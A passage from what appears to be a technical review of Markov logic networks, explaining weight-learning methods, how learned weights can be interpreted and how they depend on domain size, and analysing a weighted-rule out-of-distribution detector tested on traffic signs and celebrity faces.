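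A more serious weakness is that training predicts every fact from the true values of its neighbours, which may be unknown when the model is used. In *Markov Logic*, Domingos, Kok and colleagues warn of poor results when a query needs a long chain of inferences. *Closed-Form Learning of Markov Networks from Dependency Networks* (2012) likewise identifies long-range dependencies as the training method's main weakness.

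Predicates with many groundings can also dominate the sum. The university database has 442 people, so "x is a professor" has 442 groundings and "x is advised by y" has 195,364. When searching for new rules, Domingos and colleagues correct for this by dividing each predicate's contribution by its number of groundings.

### The university department experiment

Richardson and Domingos tested pseudo-likelihood training on the 96 rules from four volunteers, who had not seen the database. They divided the data into five research areas, such as graphics and theory, then trained on four areas and predicted who advised whom in the fifth, rotating through all five. They ran the task with all other facts known, and also in a harder version where the model had to infer who was a student and who was a professor as well.

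For comparison, the researchers used the same rules without weights, and two purely probabilistic methods, naive Bayes and a Bayesian network. Those two methods could not use rules about relations directly, so the researchers built features for them, such as the number of papers two people had written together, which only naive Bayes used.

| Method | Area under precision–recall curve, other facts known | Same, roles unknown | Average log-likelihood, other facts known | Same, roles unknown |
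|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic | 0.215 | 0.224 | −0.052 | −0.048 |
| Rules without weights | 0.059 | 0.048 | −0.135 | −0.063 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.054 | 0.044 | −1.214 | −1.140 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.072 | −0.215 |

Markov logic did best on every measure in this comparison, and hiding people's roles hardly affected its results. The areas are more informative than the log-likelihoods because very few pairs of people are adviser and student, so a method can get a good average log-likelihood by giving every pair a low probability. One unweighted set of machine-revised rules matched Markov logic's log-likelihood of −0.052 but had an area of only 0.003.

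The experiment supports combining weights with rules, but it covers only one department, and even the best area under the precision-recall curve is low. Richardson and Domingos attribute the drop in precision at around 50% recall to gaps in the database, which left too little information to identify most advising relationships.

### Training for a particular question

In the university task, the model only had to predict advising relationships, but pseudo-likelihood trained it to predict every fact in the database. Discriminative training divides the grounded predicates into evidence x, which is always observed, and query predicates y, which the model must predict, and maximises the conditional likelihood P(y | x). The gradient has the same form as before, but the expected count now covers only worlds that agree with the evidence.

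The example with a rare R shows how much the choice of objective matters. Here R is the evidence and S the query:

| What training maximises | Weight | Predicted probability of S when R is true | Predicted share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.50 | 97% | 1% |
| Pseudo-likelihood | 3.22 | 96% | 1.3% |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| (True value in the data) | | 50% | 1% |

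Conditional training gets the conditional probabilities right but the overall share of violations wrong, because it does not model how common R is. It is therefore better suited to predicting a sign's shape from its class than to judging how unusual a combination of class and shape is. Kirchheim and Ortmeier maximise the full likelihood for their outlier score.

Singla and Domingos, in *Discriminative Training of Markov Logic Networks*, adapted the voted perceptron algorithm to weight learning. It starts with all weights at zero. In each round, a search program looks for the most probable state of the query predicates given the evidence, and the algorithm uses the counts in the state it finds in place of the expected counts. It then changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the count in the data and the count in that state. After a set number of rounds, it returns each weight's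 average over all rounds. Lowd and Domingos, in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, report that discriminative training consistently outperformed pseudo-likelihood in Singla and Domingos's tests.

A single most probable state can be a poor substitute for an average over all states, though. Suppose R is always true and S is true in 90% of examples. The best weight for R ⇒ S is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. At any positive weight, the most probable state has S true in every example, so the rule holds more often in that state than in the data, and the algorithm lowers the weight. Once the weight is negative, the most probable state has S false in every example, and the algorithm raises the weight again. With small steps, the average weight ends up close to zero. Its sign may still lead to the right prediction, but it would be far too small as a penalty in an energy.

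Lowd and Domingos therefore estimate the expected counts from a few sampled states, and find that five samples per round are enough. They also address the slow convergence of simple gradient methods. In a network of 1,000 people, "friends of friends are friends" has a billion groundings and "smokers have cancer" has 1,000, so a step size that is safe for the first rule is far too small for the second. On a task of matching duplicate citations, with 6,141 weights, the variance of the largest count was more than 600,000 times that of the smallest.

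Second-order methods use these variances to adjust their steps. Diagonal Newton divides each rule's gradient by the variance of its count. Scaled conjugate gradient also chooses each new direction so that the step does not undo earlier progress. Lowd and Domingos report learning that was about ten times faster, or more accurate models in comparable time. These methods still optimise the conditional likelihood, which does not model the evidence.

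Max-margin training drops probabilities from the objective. Huynh and Mooney (2009), in *Max-Margin Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, look for weights that separate the correct answer y from every wrong answer ȳ. In terms of energy, they minimise ½Σᵢwᵢ² + Cξ subject to

E(x, ȳ) − E(x, y) ≥ Δ(y, ȳ) − ξ

where Δ can be the number of wrong labels in ȳ, ξ is the shortfall that training tolerates, and C sets the price of that shortfall. On web-page classification and citation segmentation, this generally gave higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than the best conditional-likelihood method.

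Max-margin weights do not measure how often the data obey a rule. If R is true in every example and no example breaks R ⇒ S, the best weight is 1 for any C of at least 1, regardless of the number of examples. The resulting energies can rank answers well, but e to the minus energy no longer estimates relative probability.

### Recent work and differentiable variants

Exact learning is possible for some rule sets. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* notes that learning, like inference, reduces to weighted first-order model counting, or adding up the weights of all worlds that satisfy a logical sentence. When objects are interchangeable, a program can sometimes compute this sum without listing the worlds.

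*The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (2025) builds on the known result that differentiating a probabilistic inference amounts to computing conditional probabilities. The expected count in the likelihood gradient is an example of this link. Because such calculations are differentiable, standard optimisers can train a neural network and a logical model together.

Other methods learn weights when some facts are missing. *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning* (2019) alternates between filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph with a neural model and updating the rule weights by pseudo-likelihood training. *CLARK* (2026) learns weights for candidate rules in LPMLN, the weighted logic-programming language from the previous section. It maximises the probability of each observed world, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete models consistent with it.

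Neural Markov logic networks replace the written rules with neural networks that assign a score Φ to a whole world. Jung, Marra and Kuželka (2026), in *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks*, give the gradient for the weight β on such a score as Φ(data) minus the expected value of Φ. This is the formula for ordinary rules, with a learned score in place of a count. The parameters inside the network have a similar gradient, which backpropagation computes for each world.

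The expected values must still be estimated by sampling, which becomes harder as the network learns near-absolute constraints. A sampler that changes one fact at a time rarely moves from one probable world to another when the worlds between them are improbable. An earlier remedy was to flip some facts in the training data at random, but the model then learned the corrupted data.

Jung and colleagues instead train a separate model at each of five noise levels and let the samplers exchange states, so the noisier ones help the least noisy one explore. On a benchmark of drug-like molecules, their system recovered more of the test molecules than earlier neural Markov logic networks and a general diffusion model for graphs. It also beat ordinary Gibbs sampling with the same neural scores and the same total of 500 chains, so running more chains does not alone explain the gain. But the learned constraints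 are implicit in the neural network, so a high energy can no longer be broken down into the weights of readable rules.

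## What does a learned weight tell you?

Richardson and Domingos read a rule's weight as the log-odds between a world where the rule holds and one where it fails, other things being equal. This follows from the energy, since one extra violation of a rule with weight w divides a world's probability by e^w if nothing else changes.

These are odds between two particular worlds, not the odds that the rule holds. With one object, "if R then S" is true in three of the four possible worlds, so it has a 75% probability of holding even at weight zero. Thimm, in *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks*, gives a conversion for a single grounded rule that stands alone. To make it hold with probability p, set its weight to

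w = ln(r · p/(1 − p))

where r is the number of worlds that break the rule divided by the number that satisfy it. For "if R then S", r is 1/3, so a probability of 95% requires a weight of 1.85. The plain log-odds of 95%, 2.94, would make the rule hold 98.3% of the time.

### When other things cannot stay equal

Repairing a broken rule means changing a fact, and that fact often appears in other rules. In the invented traffic-sign example, a blue, circular stop sign breaks both the colour rule (weight 3) and the shape rule (weight 4). Changing its shape to an octagon repairs only the shape rule and lowers the energy by 4, which is that rule's weight. Changing its class to yield sign repairs both rules, so the energy falls by 7.

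Sometimes one rule's truth value cannot change without changing another's. In an example of Thimm's, the rule "x has property A" has weight 2 for every object x, and the rule "c1 has property A", where c1 is one particular object, has weight −5. Read separately, the weights would give probabilities of 88% and 0.7% that c1 has the property. But both rules concern the same fact about c1, so their weights add up to −3 and the actual probability is 4.7%.

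### Different weights, same model

Two copies of a rule with weights 1 and 3 define the same model as two copies with weights 2 and 2, since only the sum of the weights matters. Both pairs therefore fit the data equally well, but a Gaussian prior selects 2 and 2 because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 instead of 10.

Duplicates are easy to spot, but different rules can also be redundant in combination:

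| Rule | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| If x is a stop sign, then x is an octagon | 4 | 2 |
| If x is an octagon, then x is a stop sign | 2 | 4 |
| x is a stop sign | 0 | −2 |
| x is an octagon | 0 | 2 |

Under both sets, a stop sign that is not an octagon has an energy of 4, an octagon that is not a stop sign has an energy of 2, and the other two combinations have an energy of 0. The two models are therefore identical, even though the rule from class to shape seems to be the stronger rule in the first set and the weaker one in the second.

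The sign of a weight depends on the wording of the rule, since a rule with weight w is equivalent to its negation with weight −w. For example, Lowd and Domingos rewrite "smoking causes cancer" as "x smokes and does not have cancer" with a negative weight.

A negative weight on "if R then S" supports "R and not S", though it is easy to misread as support for "if R then not S". For one object, a weight of −2 on "if R then S" and a weight of 2 on "if R then not S" both give S a 12% probability when R holds, but the probability of R itself is 81% with the first and 36% with the second.

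Strong weights can also cancel. Thimm points out that if a statement and its negation both have weight 10, the statement has a probability of 0.5, as it would with no rules. The probabilities therefore do not distinguish conflicting knowledge from a lack of knowledge. Thimm proposes a coherence measure that compares each rule's actual probability with the one its weight would produce alone. In one version, the score is 1 minus the largest difference between the two. Weights of 10 and −10 on the same statement score 0.5, while an empty set of rules scores 1.

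### How base rates change the other weights

Adding a single-predicate rule for every predicate, as Richardson and Domingos recommend, changes what the other weights measure. Consider two data sets in which 1% of examples break the rule "if R then S". The first is the earlier example with a rare R:

| | R and S unrelated | R and S strongly related |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples with R | 2% | 10% |
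| Share with S, among those with R | 50% | 90% |
| Share with S, among the rest | 50% | 5% |
| Weight of the rule alone | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Weight with single-predicate rules added | 0 | 5.14 |

On its own, the rule gets the same weight in both data sets because its weight depends only on the share of violations. When the single-predicate rules are added, the weight becomes the logarithm of the odds ratio between R and S. In the second data set, the odds of S are 9 to 1 when R holds and 1 to 19 when it does not, so the odds ratio is 171 and its logarithm is 5.14.

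The single-predicate weights are only a rough guide to base rates. In the second data set, R holds in 10% of examples, yet the fitted weight of the rule "R holds" is positive, at 0.69. If this were the only rule, a base rate of 10% would require a weight of −2.20. But the implication already makes R less probable, and the positive weight partly offsets this. Comparing two learned weights therefore requires taking the rest of the rule set into account.

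### How the number of objects changes a weight's effect

Consider the rule R(x) ⇒ Q with weight 0.5, where Q is a single fact about the whole domain. For instance, R(x) could mean "person x is infected" and Q "there is an outbreak". If n people are known to be infected, a world without an outbreak breaks n groundings and a world with one breaks none, so

P(Q) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5n))

The probability of an outbreak is 0.62 with one infected person and 0.993 with ten. Poole, Buchman and colleagues derive the general formula in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*. The log-odds of Q is a linear function of the number of objects with R and the number without.

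The number of objects affects the probability of Q even if nobody has observed who is infected. With the same rule and weight, that probability is 0.55 in a domain of one person, 0.90 with ten people and almost exactly 1 with a hundred. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression models* (Weitkämper, 2021) proves that for any positive weight, the probability of Q tends to 1 and that of R(x) tends to 1/2 as the domain grows. Once Q is almost certain, the rule holds whether or not x has R, so the rule's weight no longer affects the probability of R(x).

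Large domains can also make a model very sensitive to the weight of a single-predicate rule. Poole and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the weight of R(x) switches the limit of Q's probability between 0 and 1.

Modellers sometimes want an effect to grow with the number of objects. In another of their examples, a party is fun for anyone who knows at least one sociable person there. Weights of −5 for having fun and 10 for each sociable acquaintance give a 0.7% probability of having fun with no such acquaintance and 99.3% with one. Weitkämper suggests asking whether an effect depends on a count or a proportion. Whether a pupil has learned to read may depend on the number of good lessons, but the effectiveness of the teaching depends on the proportion of lessons that were good. Dividing a weight by the number of objects is suitable only when the effect depends on a proportion.

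### Can rescaling the weights fix this?

Jain, Barthels and Beetz proposed adaptive Markov logic networks in 2010. Their method learns weights from databases of several sizes and fits a function that predicts the weight for a new size. Mittal and colleagues' rescaling method divides a rule's weight by the largest number of groundings that any one fact in the rule can affect. They trained rescaled, adaptive and ordinary networks on simulated groups of 20 to 100 people and tested them on groups of 50 to 1,000. Rescaled networks did better only on the larger groups, where the accuracy of the other two kinds dropped sharply.

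But a single divisor cannot suit every fact in a rule. In a domain of n objects, Q appears in n groundings of R(x) ⇒ Q, while each R(x) appears in only one. Dividing the weight by n keeps the probability of Q from approaching 1, but it also shrinks the rule's effect on each R(x) towards zero. Weitkämper proves that the probability of R(x) then tends to 1/2, whatever the original weight. A smaller divisor would leave Q's probability tending to an extreme. He therefore prefers directed models, in which each rule influences only one predicate and can be scaled to suit it. Domingos and Lowd note that Markov logic can also normalise its weights locally, as directed models do, to cope with varying numbers of objects.

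Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, use the rule "x has property A and x is linked to y" to show a further limit. Suppose two objects have no links to themselves or each other. If they are the whole domain, the rule cannot hold, and each has property A with probability 1/2 at any weight. In a larger domain they may be linked to other objects, and a positive weight then raises the probability above 1/2, which no weight in the two-object model can match.

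*Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* raises the more basic question of how to tell whether a rescaled weight is the right one. It finds no known method that always preserves the weights' influence in large domains. However, it proves that weights keep their influence without rescaling if the rules contain no quantifiers and the language has only one predicate, which describes single objects.

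Less exact remedies can still help. In *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks*, Chen, Weitkämper and Malhotra (2024) show that the mismatch between a model's distributions at two domain sizes is bounded by a measure of how widely its weights' effects vary. Penalising large weights and dividing weights by the number of connections both reduce this variation and improved generalisation in tests on four data sets.

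### When a model transfers exactly

Jaeger and Schulte call a model projective if its probabilities for a group of objects stay the same when more objects join the domain. They prove that a Markov logic network is projective if, within each rule, every predicate has exactly the same variables. "Red objects have no link to themselves" meets this condition because both predicates use only x, but "Friends have similar smoking habits" does not because Smokes(x) leaves out y.

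The condition works because it splits the network into separate pieces, each concerning a fixed set of objects, so new objects add new pieces without affecting the old ones. It also limits what the network can express. A projective network of this kind cannot make x's smoking depend on a friend's. Chen and colleagues point out that it also cannot represent a rule for how an infection spreads between contacts.

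A detector that examines one image at a time automatically meets the condition, because every predicate in a rule such as "if x is a stop sign, then x is red and octagonal" is about the same x. But its weights still depend on overlapping rules and base rates.

### Setting weights by hand

Supporters of Markov logic value being able to see and change the weights. Domingos and Lowd say modellers can set weights by hand or learn them, and people who know a domain's structure can sometimes specify a competitive model without training data. Thimm objects that weights have "no obvious probabilistic interpretation", which makes it hard to check whether a hand-built model represents what its author intended. Richardson and Domingos accept that weights do not correspond one-to-one to the probabilities of rules, which they call an unavoidable side effect of the formalism's flexibility. The parameters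 of a Bayesian network are probabilities, but its graph must have no cycles.

Their advice is to write down the probability with which each rule should hold, treat these figures as if they were frequencies in data, and learn all the weights together. The strongly related data set above shows why this is better than converting each probability separately. Let R mean "x is a stop sign" and S mean "x is an octagon":

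| Rule | Desired probability | Weight converted separately | Resulting probability | Weight fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is a stop sign | 10% | −2.20 | 1.8% | 0.69 |
| x is an octagon | 13.5% | −1.86 | 14.7% | −2.94 |
| If x is a stop sign, then x is an octagon | 99% | 3.50 | 99.7% | 5.14 |

Each separately converted weight would be correct if its rule were the only one. Used together, they make stop signs less than a fifth as common as intended, because the implication reduces their probability a second time. The jointly fitted weights reproduce all three desired probabilities.

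The desired probabilities must be compatible with each other. If 10% of signs are stop signs and only 5% are octagons, at least 5% must be stop signs of another shape, so the rule that stop signs are octagons cannot hold for 99% of signs. Richardson and Domingos say that the rules' probabilities collectively determine all the weights. When rules are redundant, however, the probabilities determine the model but not the weights, because several sets of weights can represent the same model.

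The effect of editing a weight by hand is more predictable when the weights serve only as penalties in an outlier score. Raising the implication's weight from 5.14 to 7.14 adds 2 to the energy of every stop sign that is not an octagon and leaves every other image's energy unchanged. In the probability model, the same edit also lowers the probability of a stop sign from 10% to 9.2%.

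## How does the energy flag an unfamiliar image?

Kirchheim and Ortmeier's outlier detector grew out of LogicOOD, an earlier detector that used the same kind of rules without weights (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*). In LogicOOD, separate neural networks label an image's class, colour and shape, and a logic program checks whether the labels satisfy every rule. If any rule fails, LogicOOD rejects the image as out-of-distribution (OOD).

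The German traffic-sign benchmark has 43 classes and 40 pairs of colour and shape, which give 1,720 possible states. The rules allow 43 of them, one for each class, so only 2.5% of images would pass if the networks picked their labels at random. Some unfamiliar images pass because all three networks mistake them for the same sign. For images that pass, LogicOOD therefore computes an ordinary outlier score, a weighted sum of how unconfident the networks are.

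Kirchheim and colleagues argue that strict rejection can only help, because the rules describe what never occurs in the training distribution, so any image that breaks one must be OOD. This is true of the object's real class, colour and shape, but the logic program receives only the networks' predictions. If three networks are each right on 99% of familiar images and err independently, at least one is wrong on about 3% of those images. With ten networks the figure is nearly 10%, and most such errors break a rule. Adding rules and concepts never reverses a rejection, so Kirchheim and colleagues describe a growing system as "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe".

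They saw this on a benchmark of 16 primate classes. The class network mislabelled 18.6% of all familiar images, but 46.8% of the familiar images that the rules rejected. Such a rejection can expose a real mistake. In one traffic-sign example, the class network wrongly labelled a partly hidden sign "keep right" with 96% confidence, while the other networks got its colour and shape right. This broke a rule, but because the sign was familiar, the rejection counted as a false alarm. Kirchheim and colleagues concluded that strict logic may be "too inflexible for real-world applications" because it ignores the networks' uncertainty.

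### From pixels to a score

The 2025 detector keeps the networks and the rules, but a broken rule now raises a score instead of forcing a rejection:

1. Each concept classifier predicts one label. If the colour label is red, Red(x) is true and every other colour predicate is false.
2. The program checks each rule against these truth values.
3. It adds up the weights of the rules that hold. Call this sum S(x). The outlier score is D_M(x) = −S(x).

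If every rule holds, S(x) equals C, the total weight of all rules, and the score is −C. Breaking rule i adds its weight, wᵢ, to the score. If all 43 traffic-sign rules had the weight that Kirchheim and Ortmeier report for the stop-sign rule, 4.89, C would be 210.27. A blue, octagonal stop sign breaks the stop-sign rule, so it would raise the score from −210.27 to −205.38.

This score ranks images in the same order as the model's negative probability, −e^S/Z, and is cheaper to compute.

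The weights soften the rules, but the detector still treats each network's output as simply true or false. A colour network that narrowly prefers blue to red produces the same truth values as one that is certain of blue, so the broken stop-sign rule adds 4.89 in both cases. The detector therefore still ignores the networks' uncertainty, the flaw that Kirchheim and colleagues had blamed for LogicOOD's rigidity, although a single misreading no longer decides on its own whether an image is flagged.

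Both detectors use a separate network for each concept so that the networks don't make the same kinds of errors together. If the class and shape classifiers shared most of their layers, an unfamiliar image might cause similar errors in both. The resulting labels could then be consistent with each other and violate no rule.

### Training the weights

Kirchheim and Ortmeier first train the concept classifiers on labelled images. Nobody has to label the colours and shapes of traffic signs by hand because they follow from the class. They then fit the rule weights by maximum likelihood on in-distribution (ID) images. Z is easy to compute here because it has only 1,720 terms, one for each combination of concepts.

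The weights are trained with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves, for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. Every weight starts at −1, which makes a pair of colour and shape that breaks a class's rule e times as likely as one that obeys it. For each class, one pair obeys the rule and 39 break it, so violations have a total probability of 39e/(1 + 39e), or 99.1%. Familiar signs rarely break the rules, so the gradient raises the weights.

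The reported weight of 4.89 was probably still rising when training ended. For a stop sign, only the stop-sign rule can fail, so its weight alone determines how often the model expects the wrong colour or shape:

39e^−4.89/(1 + 39e^−4.89) = 23%

Accurate classifiers should produce far fewer violations than that on familiar stop signs. A weight of 8.26 would bring the figure down to 1%.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier want a broken rule to count for more the more often familiar images obey it. Training may not achieve this for traffic signs. All 43 rules have the same form and starting weight, so if no training image breaks any of them, they also have the same gradient at every step and end with the same weight. Differences in weight are more informative in domains with real exceptions, such as portraits, where most people with grey hair are old but some are young.

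### Learning from example outliers

An optional predicate, "x is in-distribution", helps flag unfamiliar images whose labels happen to satisfy the other rules. A separate network learns the predicate from ID images and example outliers, and the rule "every x is in-distribution" is added to the rule set. Breaking this rule adds its weight to the score, so a traffic-sign image can now break two rules instead of one. Only the new network trains on the example outliers, while the rule's weight, like all the others, is learned from ID images.

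LogicOOD could also use an extra network to check whether an image contains a traffic sign, and Kirchheim and colleagues show one case where this worked and one where it failed. In the first, the class network labelled an unrelated picture a priority-road sign with 100% confidence, and the shape and colour networks found the matching yellow square. The picture passed every sign rule, but the extra network correctly found no traffic sign. In the second, the extra network mistook a round blue object for a real sign, and the object passed every rule as "keep left".

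According to Kirchheim and Ortmeier, other methods that train on example outliers usually make the classifier less accurate on familiar images or need a special training scheme. Adding a predicate with its own network leaves the existing classifiers unchanged, but that network may still miss outliers that look unlike its training examples.

### Adding an ordinary detector

The rules use only a few labels and ignore everything else about an image. Ordinary detectors use the classifier's confidence or internal features, but have no rules about how concepts fit together. Kirchheim and Ortmeier combine the two. Since ordinary detectors produce scores on very different scales, they first convert such a detector's score D(x) into a survival probability:

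p(x) = P(D(X) ≥ D(x))

Here X is a random familiar (ID) image. If 30% of familiar images score at least as high as x, then p(x) is 0.3. For a very strange image, p(x) is close to 0.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier estimate p by fitting a generalized extreme value distribution to the detector's scores on ID data. They chose this family of curves, originally developed for maxima such as the highest flood of each year, because it matched the scores of several detectors well. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) instead count the share of reference images with a more extreme score. They point out that simpler rescaling, such as by the mean and standard deviation, leaves differences in distribution shape, such as skewness. Counting cannot rank images that are stranger than every reference image against each other, because they all get p = 0. A fitted curve often can, although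 some curves in the extreme value family also reach zero at a finite score.

The combined score is the product

D′(x) = D_M(x) · p(x) = −S(x) p(x)

As long as S is positive, this product ranges from −C, for an image that obeys every rule and has p = 1, to 0, for an image with p = 0. Broken rules reduce S and unusual features reduce p. Either change moves the product closer to 0, which raises the outlier score.

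For a continuous score, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over familiar images, as Reehorst and Schniter (2025) note in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. Half of all familiar images therefore have p below 0.5, and a twentieth have p below 0.05. If they all obey the rules, their combined scores are spread evenly between −C and 0, and the threshold that accepts 95% of them is −0.05C.

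### How much does one broken rule count?

Breaking one rule of weight w changes the product from −Cp to −(C − w)p. An image that obeys every rule would get the same score if its survival probability were p(1 − w/C) instead of p. With 43 equally weighted rules, w/C is 1/43, so one violation changes the score as much as lowering p by 2.3%.

Suppose the ordinary detector gives the blue stop sign p = 0.8, which indicates nothing unusual. Its combined score is −0.8 × 205.38 = −164.3, compared with −168.2 for a red stop sign with the same p. An image that obeys every rule would get the blue sign's score at p = 0.781, so the combined detector ranks the blue stop sign as more familiar than 78% of genuine signs. With the threshold at −0.05C, the combined detector flags a rule-abiding image if p is at most 0.05 and a rule-breaking image if p is at most 0.0512.

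Larger weights do not help, since doubling every weight doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The problem is that S includes the weights of the 42 rules that do not apply to the sign, which make up 205 of the 210 points. Even a rule that is true of every possible image can change the ranking. For example, if one image has S = 10 and p = 0.5 and another has S = 6 and p = 0.7, their products −Sp are −5 and −4.2, so the second looks stranger. Adding the rule "x is red or x is not red" with weight 20 changes the products to −15 and −18.2, so the first now looks stranger.

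The ordinary detector affects the product much more than any one rule does. If p is close to 0, the score is close to its maximum whatever the rules contribute, while a single violation barely moves it. The explanation of a score also becomes less direct, because a violation adds w to D_M but only wp to the product. The same blue stop sign gets an extra 3.9 points at p = 0.8 and 0.24 at p = 0.05.

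At least one of Kirchheim and Ortmeier's results is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Adding the rules to simplified Hopfield energy (SHE), a detector that compares an image's features with a stored average for its class, raised its AUROC on traffic signs from 84.1% to 95.0%. If p is accurate, a detector's AUROC is 1 minus the average p of the OOD images, so that average was 0.159 for SHE alone. Even if every OOD image broke a rule and no ID image did, multiplying p by 42/43 would add only 0.4 percentage points. The reported gain of 10.9 points would require each violation to remove about 69% of S.

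There are several possible explanations. The weights may be far from equal, or the software may combine the scores differently from the published formula. The fitted curve may also give many familiar and unfamiliar images almost the same p, in which case a 2.3% difference is enough to reorder them. Anyone reusing the method should check how the released code computes the product.

### What dropping the exponential changes

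Kirchheim and Ortmeier write that they can leave out Z without affecting the ranking, because p lies in a bounded interval. Leaving out Z is indeed harmless, but for a simpler reason. Dividing every product by the same positive number never changes the order, whether p is bounded or not. Their formula also drops the exponential, however, and in a product this does matter:

| | S | p | Outlier score −Sp | Outlier score −e^S p |
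|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 0.5 | −5.0 | −11,013 |
| Image B | 9 | 0.6 | −5.4 | −4,862 |

Without the exponential, A looks stranger because of its lower p. With it, B looks stranger because of its lower S.

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, ranking images by −e^S p is the same as ranking them by −S − ln p. Since S = C − E, where E is the energy and C is a constant, this is the same as ranking them by E − ln p. C drops out, so rules that do not apply no longer dilute the effect of those that do. Each violation now divides p by e^w, about 133 for the stop-sign rule.

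A sum of logarithms also resembles Fisher's method, a standard way to combine several statistical tests. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) applies this method to outlier scores after converting each score into a probability like p. The energy could be converted too, into the share of familiar images with at least as much energy. If 2% of familiar images break at least one rule and all weights are equal, this share is 1 for an image that breaks no rules and 0.02 for an image that breaks one. The penalty then depends on how often familiar images break rules, including through classifier errors, rather than on when weight training stopped.

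For the blue stop sign with p = 0.8, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | p at which a rule-abiding image looks equally strange | Flagged at p ≤ 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| LogicOOD | none; any violation means rejection | yes |
| Product without the exponential, −Sp | 0.78 | no |
| Product with the exponential, −e^S p | 0.006 | yes |
| Fisher's method, if 2% of familiar images break a rule | 0.016 | yes |

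Restoring the exponential would bring back much of LogicOOD's rigidity. At a weight of 4.89, a rule-breaking image with p = 1 would get the same outlier score as a rule-abiding one with p = 0.0075, so a familiar sign with one misread colour would almost always trigger an alarm. A compromise would be to rank images by λE − ln p and choose λ on validation images. λ would be small for unreliable classifiers and large for reliable ones.

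Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful here because some ordinary detectors use the confidence of the same networks that supply the labels. Blur can make a network less confident and also make it misread a colour, so Fisher's sum of logarithms would count one fault twice.

### When the rule score turns positive

If the rules that hold have a negative total weight, S is negative and D_M is positive. The product then gives a higher outlier score for a higher p, which is backwards. With S = −2, for example, an image that the other detector rates as ordinary (p = 0.9) scores 1.8, while one it rates as strange (p = 0.1) scores 0.2.

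If only a few rule-breaking images have a negative S, they still score above every image with a positive S, and only their order among themselves is reversed. But if C is negative, the reversal affects the images that obey every rule. The starting weights of −1 give a C of −43, so before training the product ranks the most typical traffic signs as the strangest.

Training should correct this for traffic signs, but small sets of loose rules could still have the problem. For portraits, Kirchheim and Ortmeier's automatic search selected the rule that anyone with heavy make-up has grey hair. Many faces violate this rule, so its weight could well be negative. Adding a large constant to S would make every value positive but also weaken every rule, just as the trivial rule about red did. In the version that ranks images by E − ln p, a smaller p always raises the outlier score, regardless of the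 weights' signs.

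## How well does it work on traffic signs and faces?

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested their detector on German traffic signs and celebrity portraits. The rules for the 43 classes of sign were known in advance because regulations fix each sign's colour and shape. The portraits come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face images, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young", "male" and "wearing lipstick". Faces have no such regulations, so a search program had to find the rules.

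The unfamiliar test images came from eight sources: cropped and resized versions of two photograph collections (LSUN and TinyImageNet), two kinds of random noise, photographs of places, and photographs of plants and animals. Each result averages ten training runs with different random seeds. None of the sources is a collection of altered or foreign traffic signs, so the experiments did not test the blue stop sign example that motivates the method.

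| Detector | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Faces: AUROC | Faces: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 86.17% | 93.76% | 51.06% | 91.64% |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% | 84.13% | 41.63% |
| Ensemble | 99.80% | 0.86% | 83.43% | 43.09% |
| Ensemble with strict rules | 99.85% | 0.48% | 54.46% | 76.55% |
| Ensemble with weighted rules | 99.89% | 0.54% | 90.42% | 24.84% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.23% | 1.85% | 95.12% | 17.77% |
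| Mahalanobis with weighted rules | 99.71% | 1.20% | 96.01% | 14.17% |
| Ensemble with weighted rules and example outliers | 99.95% | 0.13% | 97.42% | 8.34% |

The strict rules come from LogicOOD, the earlier detector, whose rules have no weights. Kirchheim and colleagues (2024) defined the ensemble as the average of the confidence-based outlier scores from all the concept classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features are from the average features of the nearest training class, accounting for how the features vary together.

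### Why the rules alone stop at 86% on signs

Because a traffic-sign image can break only the rule for its predicted class, equal weights leave just two possible scores, and many pairs of images tie. AUROC then depends only on how often each kind of image breaks a rule:

AUROC = ½ + ½ (share of OOD images that break a rule − share of ID images that do)

Because the score takes only two values, an AUROC of 86.16% means that the share of images breaking a rule was 72.3 percentage points higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar signs. Familiar signs hardly ever break a rule. In the 2024 experiments, a version with strict rules and an extra traffic-sign network had an FPR95 of 0.13%. Its score also takes only two values, so this was the share of familiar signs it rejected. If the 2025 networks were similarly accurate, about 72% of unfamiliar images broke a rule and 28% broke none.

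The FPR95 of 93.76% is the share of familiar signs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers, not the share that the rules reject. The 2024 experiments used PyTorch-OOD, which sets the threshold this way. If only 72% of outliers break a rule, catching 95% requires flagging every image, so FPR95 is 100%, as Kirchheim and colleagues reported for strict rules in 2024.

The 2025 figure fits the same definition. Ten seeds and eight sources make 80 runs. If more than 95% of outliers broke a rule in three runs on one source and two runs on another, FPR95 would be close to zero in those five runs and 100% in the other 75. That would give the reported mean of 93.76% and, if the error is calculated across sources, the reported standard error of 4.19 points. If the threshold were instead set to accept at least 95% of familiar signs, FPR95 would be about 28%, the share of outliers that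 break no rule.

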